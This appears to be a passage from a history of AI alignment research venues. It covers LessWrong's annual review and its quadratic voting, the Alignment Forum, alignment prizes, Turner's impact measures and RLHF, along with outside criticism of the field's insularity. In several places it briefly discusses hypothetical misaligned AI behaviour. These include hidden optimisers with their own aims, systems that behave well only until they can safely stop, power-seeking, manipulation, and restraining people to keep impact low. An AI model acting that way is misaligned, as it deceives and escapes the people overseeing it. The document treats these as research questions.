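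Arnold wanted a level above curation, for posts that other people had examined and the author had probably rewritten. He was unsure whether a crowd or a few trusted thinkers should examine them, but he was confident that the reviewers should look at older posts, because a year after reading a new idea that can feel exciting, readers know whether they have used it. He also hoped to learn which popular posts people believed, since they upvote interesting guesses as well as claims they accept.

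### Nominations, reviews and votes

In the first year, users with at least 1,000 karma could nominate posts and explain how they had been useful. According to *The Review Phase* (2019), 75 posts received the two nominations they needed. For the next month or so, users reviewed these posts, assessing what each had added and whether its reasoning was sound. Authors could reply and revise their work. The team offered $2,000 in prizes for the best posts and up to $2,000 for the best reviews. Team members were not eligible for either prize.

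Voting was also limited to users with 1,000 karma. In the second review, of posts from 2019, anyone who had registered before 2019 could nominate and vote, as *The LessWrong 2019 Review* (2020) explained. But the team gave more weight to users with 1,000 karma when it chose posts for the books.

Arnold had first planned to have voters rate each post from 1 to 10. The team used quadratic voting instead, in which strong votes cost disproportionately more than weak ones. Each voter had 500 points to spend on votes for or against posts. In the first review, someone spent 465 points on a vote of −30 against a post called "Realism about Rationality". Since 465 is the sum of the numbers from 1 to 30, each extra unit of strength evidently cost one point more than the last. A vote of strength n, for or against, therefore cost

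1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

| How a voter might use 500 points | Cost of each vote | Points spent | Combined strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote of 31 | 496 | 496 | 31 |
| Nine votes of 10 | 55 | 495 | 90 |
| Fifty votes of 4 | 10 | 500 | 200 |
| Seventy-five votes of 3 | 6 | 450 | 225 |

A voter could express one very strong opinion, but only by giving up most of their influence over the other posts. People who did not want to do the arithmetic could choose simple answers such as "No", which the software converted to numbers. It never converted a single "No" to anything stronger than −6, so whoever cast the −30 must have chosen a vote that strong deliberately.

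Some voters noticed that they could sometimes use fewer points by lowering all their votes equally, which kept the gaps between posts the same. For example, giving nine posts a 10 and the other 66 a zero took 495 points, but giving them 9 and −1 took only 405 + 66 = 471. Authors could not vote on their own posts, so they had a further reason to mark everyone else's down. One author admitted subtracting 2 from all his votes, partly for this reason, but doubted that many others had done the same. Users suggested that the software adjust each ballot so that its average was zero. A member of the team was reluctant because he wanted a positive vote to mean that the voter had liked the post.

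### The posts that won

*2018 Review* (2020) reports that 59 of the 430 eligible users (14%) voted. In the second year, 88 people, 61 of them with at least 1,000 karma, voted on 116 posts. The table shows the first year's top ten posts and, from *2019 Review* (2021), the top ten among those 61 voters. The marked 2018 posts are those the team classed as being about AI, and the marked 2019 posts are those that deal with AI alignment.

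| Rank | Posts from 2018 | Posts from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Embedded Agents", Demski and Garrabrant (AI) | "What failure looks like", Christiano (AI) |
| 2 | "The Rocket Alignment Problem", Yudkowsky (AI) | "Risks from Learned Optimization: Introduction", Hubinger and colleagues (AI) |
| 3 | "Local Validity as a Key to Sanity and Civilization", Yudkowsky | "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", Demski (AI) |
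| 4 | "Arguments about fast takeoff", Christiano (AI) | "Book Review: The Secret Of Our Success", Alexander |
| 5 | "The Costly Coordination Mechanism of Common Knowledge", Pace | "Being the (Pareto) Best in the World", johnswentworth |
| 6 | "Toward a New Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation", Demski (AI) | "Rule Thinkers In, Not Out", Alexander |
| 7 | "Anti-social Punishment", Sustrik | "Book summary: Unlocking the Emotional Brain", Sotala |
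| 8 | "The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life", Alexander | "Asymmetric Justice", Mowshowitz |
| 9 | "Babble", alkjash | "Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her", Davis |
| 10 | "The Loudest Alarm Is Probably False", orthonormal | "1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled", Alexander |

"Embedded Agents" is the opening post of *Embedded Agency*. Shah's post on coherence arguments finished just outside the top ten in the first review. Only 20 of the 75 posts in that review were about AI, but they did better than that share would suggest, and AI posts took the first three places in the second year. Voters put some demanding posts at the top, despite the old worry that votes favour easy material.

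The exact order is less meaningful, because about 17 people voted on a typical post in the first review, and two or three of them could move it ten places. The team also made mistakes. For half of the voting period, the software listed the posts with the fewest nominations first, and 15 to 30% more people voted on those posts. The software also deducted too few points for negative votes, which the team corrected afterwards. The team threw out one ballot that had used 10,000 points.

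### Rank and karma

The highest-scoring post of 2018, Alexei Andreev's history of Arbital, was not in the review. Among the posts that were, the correlation between karma and the vote was 0.355, so karma accounted for about 13% of the variation in the results. Without one unusual post, "Affordance Widths", the correlation was 0.425, or about 18%. A reader who plotted the figures found that posts with more karma tended to do better in the vote up to about 150 points, but the pattern was much less clear above that. He suspected that very popular posts attract upvotes because they are already popular. Another explanation was that every vote on the site counted at the voter's full strength until June 2018, which could have inflated some scores.

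Oliver Habryka wrote that karma and rank had shown little correlation in either year, and called this an important check on whether the review was worth the trouble. In the review for 2019, "1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled" came tenth and "Turning air into bread" finished in the bottom half, though a 2025 copy of LessWrong's list of posts gives them nearly equal karma, at 104 and 103 points. But a low correlation shows only that the vote differed from karma, which would also happen if the voters were few and had not read most of the posts.

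### What alignment researchers thought

After the first vote, the team counted the ballots of Alignment Forum users separately. In that count, "Are Minimal Circuits Daemon-Free?" rose into the overall top ten. In that post, Christiano asked whether even the smallest program for a task might contain a hidden optimiser with its own aims.

Several people asked for the same count in the second year, but the published results do not include one. Two voters said they had skipped many alignment posts because they could not judge them. Another user replied that AI posts had received about as many votes as other posts, and that ranking posts by average vote gave almost the same order as ranking them by total. Skipped votes are therefore unlikely to have affected the ranking much, though specialists might still have disagreed with the people who voted.

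"Thoughts on Human Models" ranked low in the vote, which dismayed one of Garrabrant's colleagues, who considered it one of the five or so most important alignment posts of the previous five years. It argued that most plans for safe AI need a system that models people in detail, and that such modeling could itself be dangerous. One of its authors thought it had failed to catch on because it offered no alternative. In the debate that followed, he said he saw no clear line between safe and dangerous reasoning about people, since a system that can predict them is close to being able to manipulate them. He thought it might be easier to build a system that reasons only about something like transistors. A critic answered that a system trained to design transistors would mostly learn about transistors even if a person supervised it. The review was supposed to produce this kind of discussion, but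 it took place after the vote. The colleague had not written a review because he was short of time and, not being an alignment researcher, thought his opinion should carry little weight.

Reviews could also count against a well-known post. One of the 2019 candidates, nominated by two people, was a debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and others about whether advanced AI systems would tend to seek power. A reviewer quoted in *2019 Review* then called it historically important but lacking in formal grounding, and wrote that he "wouldn't dream of introducing someone to these concepts via this debate". It received only negative votes, and even one of its nominators did not vote for it. The review was probably not the only reason, since some voters may have thought that a copied debate did not belong in a collection of essays.

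Katja Grace's "But exactly how complex and fragile?", which questioned the claim that small errors easily ruin human values, was better received. In a review that appears in the Alignment Forum's *Reviews (All Years)*, one reviewer said he had thought about the subject for a year and came back to her post "with renewed appreciation". He turned his review into a separate post.

### Prestige and a small electorate

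"Affordance Widths" scored −140 in the first vote, mainly because many voters did not want its author in a LessWrong book. Arnold thought its central idea was basically true, though not good enough for the book. He doubted it would have scored so low if voters had not known who wrote it, and worried that they had judged other posts partly by prestige too. The team had foreseen this risk, but if it had asked only about truth and then used the answers to fill a book, strategic voters would have had more influence than honest ones. In future, Arnold wanted to ask voters separately whether a post was useful, whether its reasoning was sound and whether it belonged in public.

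Another complaint was that few people had taken part. A critic pointed out that the team had promoted the vote heavily, including by emailing inactive users, and a commenter under *Voting Phase of 2018 LW Review* noticed that the team had also extended the deadline. Thirty-nine people wrote the 120 reviews, and a few of them wrote most. One member of the team said it was not obvious that the project had been worth it, though he expected many of the benefits to come later.

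The voters also knew many of the authors. MIRI researchers wrote four of the top ten posts from 2018, and Ben Pace, who helped run the site, wrote a fifth. Arnold's own posts took twelfth to fourteenth place in the second year. Nobody has shown that these posts did not deserve their places, but the review could not show that they did, because its voters came from the same community as the authors.

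This mattered most for alignment. Arnold suggested a separate review of alignment work, which might include work published elsewhere. Shah objected that people with MIRI's general outlook would be grading research whose methods they did not believe in. By his count, the Forum's active users included only two people from CHAI, one from OpenAI and one from DeepMind, although OpenAI's safety team alone probably had more than ten members. He gave the example of a newcomer using the results to decide where to work. Another researcher saw nothing wrong with members of one school of thought telling each other which outside papers they found valuable, and argued that anyone who picked up a wrong idea could be talked out of it. Shah answered that people rarely abandon the first outlook they absorb. Habryka was proud of the LessWrong review, but acknowledged in *Review AI Alignment posts* that it is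 hard to set common standards for a field that has not yet agreed on its foundations.

### The printed sets

The first set of books, *A Map that Reflects the Territory*, went on sale in December 2020. *The LessWrong 2018 Book is Available for Pre-order* (Pace, 2020) says it contained 41 of the top-voted essays, chosen from more than 2,000 posts. The five small volumes were called Epistemology, Agency, Coordination, Curiosity and Alignment. Arnold had expected print to encourage authors to tidy up their work, since a book is much harder to correct than a web page.

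After the vote, one user asked why anyone would want such a book, and guessed that the team mainly wanted to say it had published one. The team planned only 500 sets, at $29 each. It sold that many within 48 hours, according to an email quoted in *What is the meta-rational thing to do here?* (2020), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Sales had reached 1,600 by the time of *Final Day to Order LW Books by Christmas for US* (2020), and passed 2,000 soon afterwards. More than 96% of customers bought a single set, so there were nearly as many buyers as sets, and more than thirty buyers for every voter, though the sales figures don't show how many of them read the alignment volume.

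The second set, *The Engines of Cognition*, followed in December 2021. Its four volumes covered trust, modularity, incentives and failure, and alignment no longer had its own volume. A third collection, *The Carving of Reality*, is dated August 2023 in LessWrong's list of its books.

The books also reached at least one reader outside the community, William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland. He described the first set in *Review of A Blog Book based on the Less Wrong Blog* (2021) and then reviewed the second. Gasarch (2022) liked that many essays raised points he had not considered, but thought some went on too long. He thought the essays on AI were the worst, and they made him want to tell their authors to try their ideas out instead of talking about them. Some of those essays concerned systems that nobody could build in 2019, so their authors had little to try.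 But few of the people who had voted for the essays were likely to make this complaint.

The EA Forum borrowed the annual review's format for *Effective Altruism: The First Decade* (2021), with a modified form of quadratic voting. *Announcing 'The LeastWrong' and review winner post pages* (kave, 2024) introduced a LessWrong page that shows the top 50 posts from each year's review, sorted into six virtual books. Two of the books are about AI, one on strategy and one on technical safety.

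## Which ideas spread, and how much the venues had to do with it

*Embedded Agency* opened the AI Alignment Forum, won a joint first prize in the AI Alignment Prize, and included the top post in LessWrong's first annual review. But largely the same circle of people wrote, judged and promoted the work each time. The table compares the venues.

| Venue | Years | Who decided | Who could enter | Reward | What lasted | Audience |
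|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old LessWrong | 2009–2018 | Voters, a few editors | Anyone with enough karma | Karma, front page | Yudkowsky's essays, the wiki | 27,600 page views a day in 2012 |
| Agent Foundations Forum | 2015–2018 | Members, administrators | Members; others by link | Likes, membership | Posts, moved to the Alignment Forum | Few contributors |
| LessWrong 2.0 | 2017– | Weighted votes, moderators | Anyone with an account | Karma, curation | Sequences, curated posts | About 40,000 votes in 2020 |
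| AI Alignment Prize | 2017–2019 | Two organisers, their funder | Anyone with recent work | Money | Lists of winners | 10 to just over 40 entries a round |
| Alignment Newsletter | 2018–2022 | Shah and his helpers | Any work they noticed | A summary and an opinion | Public spreadsheet | Over 2,600 subscribers |
| Alignment Forum | 2018– | Members, administrators | 50 to 100 members; others by promotion | Forum karma | All accepted posts | Several hundred contributors |
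| Launch sequences | 2018–2019 | LessWrong team, researchers | Chosen authors | Prominence | Three ordered introductions | Unknown |
| Annual review | 2019– | Users with enough karma or an old enough account | Posts from an earlier year | A place in the books, small prizes | Books, a page of winners | 59 voters, then 88; over 2,000 first sets sold |

The audience figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the venues. But the same people appear in most of the rows. Paul Christiano paid for the prize, wrote one of the launch sequences and came first in the review of 2019 posts. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI won prizes, wrote another sequence and topped the first review. Rohin Shah compiled the third sequence and chose what the newsletter covered. Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace helped run LessWrong and the Forum, and the prize's organisers thanked them for their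 help. The people judging ideas in these venues had all been reading one another's work, so an idea that won a prize, appeared in the newsletter and finished high in the review had not received three independent favourable verdicts.

The venues differed most in what they offered an unknown writer. LessWrong and the prize were open to anyone, unlike the two specialist forums. The newsletter didn't pay authors, but it could bring their papers to readers who had never heard of them.

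### Impact measures, from a spare-time idea to a paper

Alexander Turner's work passed through most of these venues in about a year. He worked on impact measures, which score how much an AI system changes the world so that its designers can penalise changes nobody asked for. In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), Dario Amodei, Christiano and colleagues described a robot that earns a reward for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because its reward depends only on the box.

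Turner, posting as TurnTrout, quoted this example in *Worrying about the Vase* and proposed a remedy called whitelisting, in which the robot loses points for any change that isn't on a list of permitted changes. The list might include moving a box, but it wouldn't include breaking a vase. Turner was a student researching computational molecule design at the time. He later said the core idea came to him within an hour of starting to think about the 2016 paper, and that he developed it over several months on his daily walks, in the shower and in dull classes.

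Demski replied under *Worrying about the Vase* that the most damning fault of whitelisting was "clinginess". A robot that loses points whenever a vase breaks, whoever breaks it, has a reason to restrain a careless child, and by extension to stop everyone from changing anything. Demski thought that adding a safeguard to an AI system with the right goals should not give it the wrong ones, and whitelisting failed this test. Another commenter suggested penalising only changes that would not have happened if the robot had done nothing. They also raised the problem of offsetting, in which an agent cures cancer and then kills as many people as it saved to keep its total impact low.

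Demski also objected to Turner's claim that whitelisting would help with safety in the short to medium term. He wanted methods that would still work for very intelligent systems. He later apologised for antagonising a newcomer. Turner admitted that he had flinched, but he had told himself that criticism from Demski was likely to be good.

At first Turner thought solving clinginess would be a productive use of his whole summer. He found an answer after about five hours, on a flight from Amsterdam to Portland, then spent three hours formalising it and five more on the presentation. LessWrong clearly contributed, because a specialist there gave Turner, a student with no publications on the subject, a detailed objection, which he answered in his next post. Mowshowitz and Slepnev then gave the two posts a single award, so the prize rewarded the exchange as well as the original idea. But Turner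 had worked on whitelisting for his application to CHAI, and would probably have developed it without either venue.

Later in 2018 he replaced the list with attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method whose later tests appeared in issue 105 of the newsletter. It penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue some extra goals besides its task. With the scaling that *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes as a natural choice, the agent's adjusted reward R′ for taking action a in situation s is

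R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| / ΣQᵢ(s, a₀)

Here R is the reward for the task and a₀ is a baseline action, such as doing nothing. Qᵢ is how much the agent could achieve on extra goal i after acting, and λ sets how cautious the agent should be.

Suppose the robot has two extra goals, arranging flowers and sorting books, and could score 10 on each if it stood still. If it breaks the vase, it could score only 2 on flowers. That is a change of 8 out of a total of 20, or 0.4, which is multiplied by λ, here 5, to give a penalty of 2 points. The direct route earns 5 points for the task, or 3 after the penalty. A detour round the vase earns 4 and has no penalty, because the robot could still score 10 on both extra goals, so it takes the detour.

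The formula also deals with clinginess in simple cases. If a child is about to break the vase, the loss will happen even if the robot does nothing, so the robot isn't penalized for allowing it. Saving the vase would change what the robot could achieve, so the robot would lose points for doing so. The formula penalizes gains as well as losses, so the robot also loses points for acquiring new abilities.

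This version won Turner a first prize in the last round of the AI Alignment Prize, and CHAI (2019), where he had been an intern, publicised the award. In February 2019 the method appeared as a paper, *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). According to the abstract in Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the paper included a proof that Q-learning, a standard learning method, converges when an agent uses AUP. It also reported tests in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares, where AUP compared favourably with a method that penalises an agent for making situations unreachable.

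Shah then helped spread the idea through his newsletter and his talk, in which he listed AUP among ways of preventing catastrophes. The hope was that a system with such a penalty could still do useful things, such as advise on new laws, but could not engineer a pandemic.

Some of the people who helped Turner doubted that his subject, impact measures, mattered. In his explanation of a grant for Turner, Habryka wrote that impact measures were very unlikely to bring much progress on the core problems of alignment, and that other researchers he had talked to agreed. He wanted people to see the grant as an endorsement of how Turner worked, not of his topic. Turner quoted this in *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, a question he posted on LessWrong. One reader replied that low impact is what people need if they have the technology to transform the world, have decided not to use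 it, and worry about transforming the world by accident, but thought that situation unlikely.

Later researchers have treated the method as promising but limited. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that impact measures work only in fairly simple settings such as gridworlds, because they require an agent to observe the state of its surroundings. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* tries to overcome this kind of limit. It replaces the Q-values with any scoring function the designer chooses and adjusts λ while the system runs, which gives a guarantee about the long-run rate of bad outcomes.

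Research on side effects would have existed without LessWrong. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein wrote a paper on low-impact AI in 2017, and Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind and her colleagues published the reachability approach. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), a paper on AI agents that operate software tools, cites Krakovna's paper as its reference for avoiding side effects. The venues had more influence on Turner's version of the idea, and very likely on his career, than on whether anyone studied side effects.

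### Counting posts and papers

One researcher's progress can't show what happened across the field. For *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Jan Kirchner and colleagues collected posts from the Alignment Forum and papers from arXiv, a public server where researchers put papers before peer review or without it. A language model turned the text describing each article into a list of numbers, giving similar numbers to articles on similar subjects. An algorithm then sorted the articles into five groups, and the researchers looked at what was in each group and named it:

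- agent alignment, about systems that act in an environment;
- alignment foundations, about basic concepts and theory;
- tool alignment, about systems such as language models that turn an input into an output;
- AI governance;
- value alignment, about learning what people prefer and stopping systems from acting against it.

Work on foundations appeared mainly on the Forum, as one would expect from its origins, and work on governance mainly as papers. Output was also concentrated among a few researchers. A chart in the project's forum summary, *A descriptive not prescriptive overview of current AI*, lists six with more than 60 articles each.

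The map has several weaknesses. The researchers chose to have five groups, and a different number would have changed the boundaries. Forum posts and academic papers differ in style, so the algorithm may have sorted them partly on that basis. A count of articles gives a two-page note the same weight as a year's work and doesn't measure whether anyone read either. Kirchner and colleagues found that a program trained on their collection could pick out relevant papers they had missed. Their data at first showed alignment papers becoming rarer, but they traced the fall to a fault in the data and corrected it.

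Other figures also suggest that the Forum mattered a great deal to a small group. The LessWrong post *Unintentional AI safety research* reports that about half of respondents to a 2022 survey by Thibodeau and colleagues called the Forum their main platform for sharing research. It also reports that 15,920 different authors submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2019. The Forum had several hundred contributors in 2021.

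The timing is another reason not to give the venues too much credit. In *AI safety* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic analysed the field's publications and found that research increased significantly from 2015 on. LessWrong was then in decline and most of the other venues did not exist yet, so something else started the growth, though the venues may have helped to sustain it.

People kept reading some forum posts because courses assigned them. Richard Ngo's 2021 reading list for AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course, included Christiano's "What failure looks like" and Ngo's own "AGI safety from first principles", both of which had appeared on the Forum. Students were assigned them alongside papers from the big laboratories and could read them without knowing about karma or promotion. However, Ngo had summarised papers for Shah's newsletter, so his choices are weak evidence of what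 outsiders valued.

### Learning from human preferences

The alignment idea that spread furthest did not depend on these venues. In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017), Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained systems on people's judgements. A person watches two short clips of a system's behaviour and picks the better one. After many such choices, a second model learns to give each clip a score r, such that the probability of a person preferring clip A to clip B is

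P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If A scores 1 point more than B, the predicted chance that people will prefer A is 73%, and with a 3-point lead it is 95%. The developers then train the system to behave in ways that earn high scores. About 900 choices were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which would be very hard to specify in code.

Developers later used the same approach, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to make language models follow instructions, and it has become routine. Lyngkhoi, Chawla and colleagues (2026), in *AlignTune*, call this kind of training after the main training run "central to deploying large language models". They offer a toolkit for it, so they have a reason to stress its importance, but the existence of standard tools also suggests that many people use the method. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) has a separate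 chapter on learning from feedback.

RLHF spread because companies could build better products with it, which was a stronger incentive than a curated post or a prize of a few thousand dollars. Readers of these venues also had little warning that it would spread. Christiano later wrote that by 2017 he expected RLHF to work well with language models. He said this affected his choice of research and his discussions inside OpenAI but was not clear in his public writing. Someone who followed him only on his blog and the Forum would have learned a lot about iterated amplification and less about RLHF, which became important first.

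Still, the laboratories and the forums shared ideas and were not rivals. Christiano had been writing about alignment online for years before the 2017 paper, and he paid other people to do the same. The venues seem to have influenced vocabulary more than techniques. *Embedded Agency* introduced many readers to mesa-optimizers, and Shah's talk distinguished "outer" alignment, giving a system the right goal, from "inner" alignment, making sure it adopts that goal. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), an academic study by Roytburg and Miller, cites a Forum post on the same distinction. That is only one citation, but terms can spread this way without anyone adopting the methods that came with them.

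The kind of theory MIRI wrote is less prominent in recent accounts of the field. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes sampling alignment papers from four areas: RLHF, safety evaluation, the study of models' inner workings, and robustness. The list does not include decision theory or embedded agency. A sample of papers will miss work published on forums, but it does reflect what a researcher from outside the field would now take alignment to be.

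### Criticism from outside

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, studied these institutions in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (First Monday, 2024). They examined web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argued that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, the distant future and existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and that its recruiting and research reinforce each other.

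Their introduction describes an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job building language models and spends her evenings reading safety papers posted on the forums. She realises only later that the community that influenced these decisions also influences how companies, journalists and governments think about AI. They worry that claims about AI risk gain authority because the same community trains the people, funds the work and judges the results.

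Authors, judges and summarisers overlapped in the alignment venues, which supports much of this. But the single community the paper describes also contained serious disagreements. Christiano thought MIRI was putting off the hard problems and still paid its researchers prize money, and Habryka funded work on a subject he thought unpromising. Ahmed and her colleagues could answer that people can argue for years about methods without questioning the assumptions they share, such as that very powerful AI is coming and that its goals are the main danger. Someone who rejected those assumptions would have had little reason to join the Forum and little chance of being admitted.

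The paper got almost no response on LessWrong. The post sharing its abstract and introduction has three comments. One reader found the text hard to read and could not identify its main point, the person who posted the link explained that someone else had written the paper, and the third comment was about formatting. Three comments are not a fair sample of the site, but one might have expected a community confident in its open discussion to argue back.

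Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a similar case with more sympathy for the researchers. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told the magazine that until quite recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe". In 2023 he had listed the reasons researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in machine learning venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write such papers, or they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it. Academics who study language complained that newcomers from the safety community, who rarely engaged with academic venues, kept rediscovering existing methods. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also one of the largest funders of AI safety.

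Researchers' main defence of their separate venues is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Peer review in computer science has also become unreliable, with overworked reviewers passing papers to ChatGPT. These are good reasons to publish online first, but they don't explain why so few people sought outside criticism afterwards.

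Academic venues are not neutral either. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the special issue in which Ahmed's paper appeared, argued in their introduction that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications (quoted in Hendrix, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, 2024). Shah, by contrast, had heard second-hand of a reviewer who found a paper technically solid but wanted to reject it because its motive was the safety of human-level AI, which the reviewer did not believe in. Roytburg and Miller analysed more than 6,000 papers and found that AI safety and AI ethics researchers both tended to cite their own camp. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) draws on this result to recommend that conferences separate the different kinds of alignment work and choose reviewers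 for each.

### Work that was hard to test

Some people in the community complained that much of its theory could never turn out to be wrong. On LessWrong, a user who had taken part in alignment debates since 2019 agreed that alignment theorising was often "philosophizing and vibing" that made no predictions anyone could check before AI systems began to take over.

His example was a 2019 post by Shah and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov about household robots that break things because their designers forgot to mention what should stay the same. He thought that if by 2029 someone built a robot that cleaned a room well, left the vases alone and let its owner switch it off, researchers would have solved a substantial part of the problem as people described it in 2019. But he expected many LessWrong users to reply that nobody had ever considered this the hard part. He accepted that other arguments for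 worry still held, including the danger that a system will behave differently in unfamiliar situations.

Christiano replied that he had long expected AI systems to predict what people would approve of well before they became dangerous. His main fears were plans too clever for people to evaluate and systems that behave well only until they can safely stop. He also said he had wrongly expected training on long tasks by trial and error to matter much more by then, and had overestimated the value of dividing a task among many helpers when a model could reason through it step by step. This made amplification look both harder and less necessary. Another user later asked whether newer reasoning models meant he had been less wrong than he thought. These specific errors suggest his views were at least partly testable, though he listed them only after several years and a challenge.

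Shah conceded more, saying that when he joined the field in 2017 he had thought the problem was to write a utility function for an AI system to maximise, a view he now called "clearly wrong". The *Value Learning* sequence came largely out of his move away from this view. He also warned against reading too much into posts and papers aimed at machine learning researchers, because authors could not always give their real reasons in them.

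Work published as papers is not necessarily better tested. A pilot for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* found no worst-case evaluation in the papers it reviewed on RLHF or on models' inner workings. The pilot covered only ten papers, and one person classified them, so its results are preliminary.

In the LessWrong argument, another user quoted Demski's reply to Turner's whitelisting post as evidence that people had seen the difficulty at the time. Demski had warned that a large body of work might stop today's systems from breaking vases but fail badly for very intelligent ones, and so make the problem worse. The critic thought Demski was asking for solutions that would keep working as systems became more capable, not claiming that a safe cleaning robot would tell researchers nothing.
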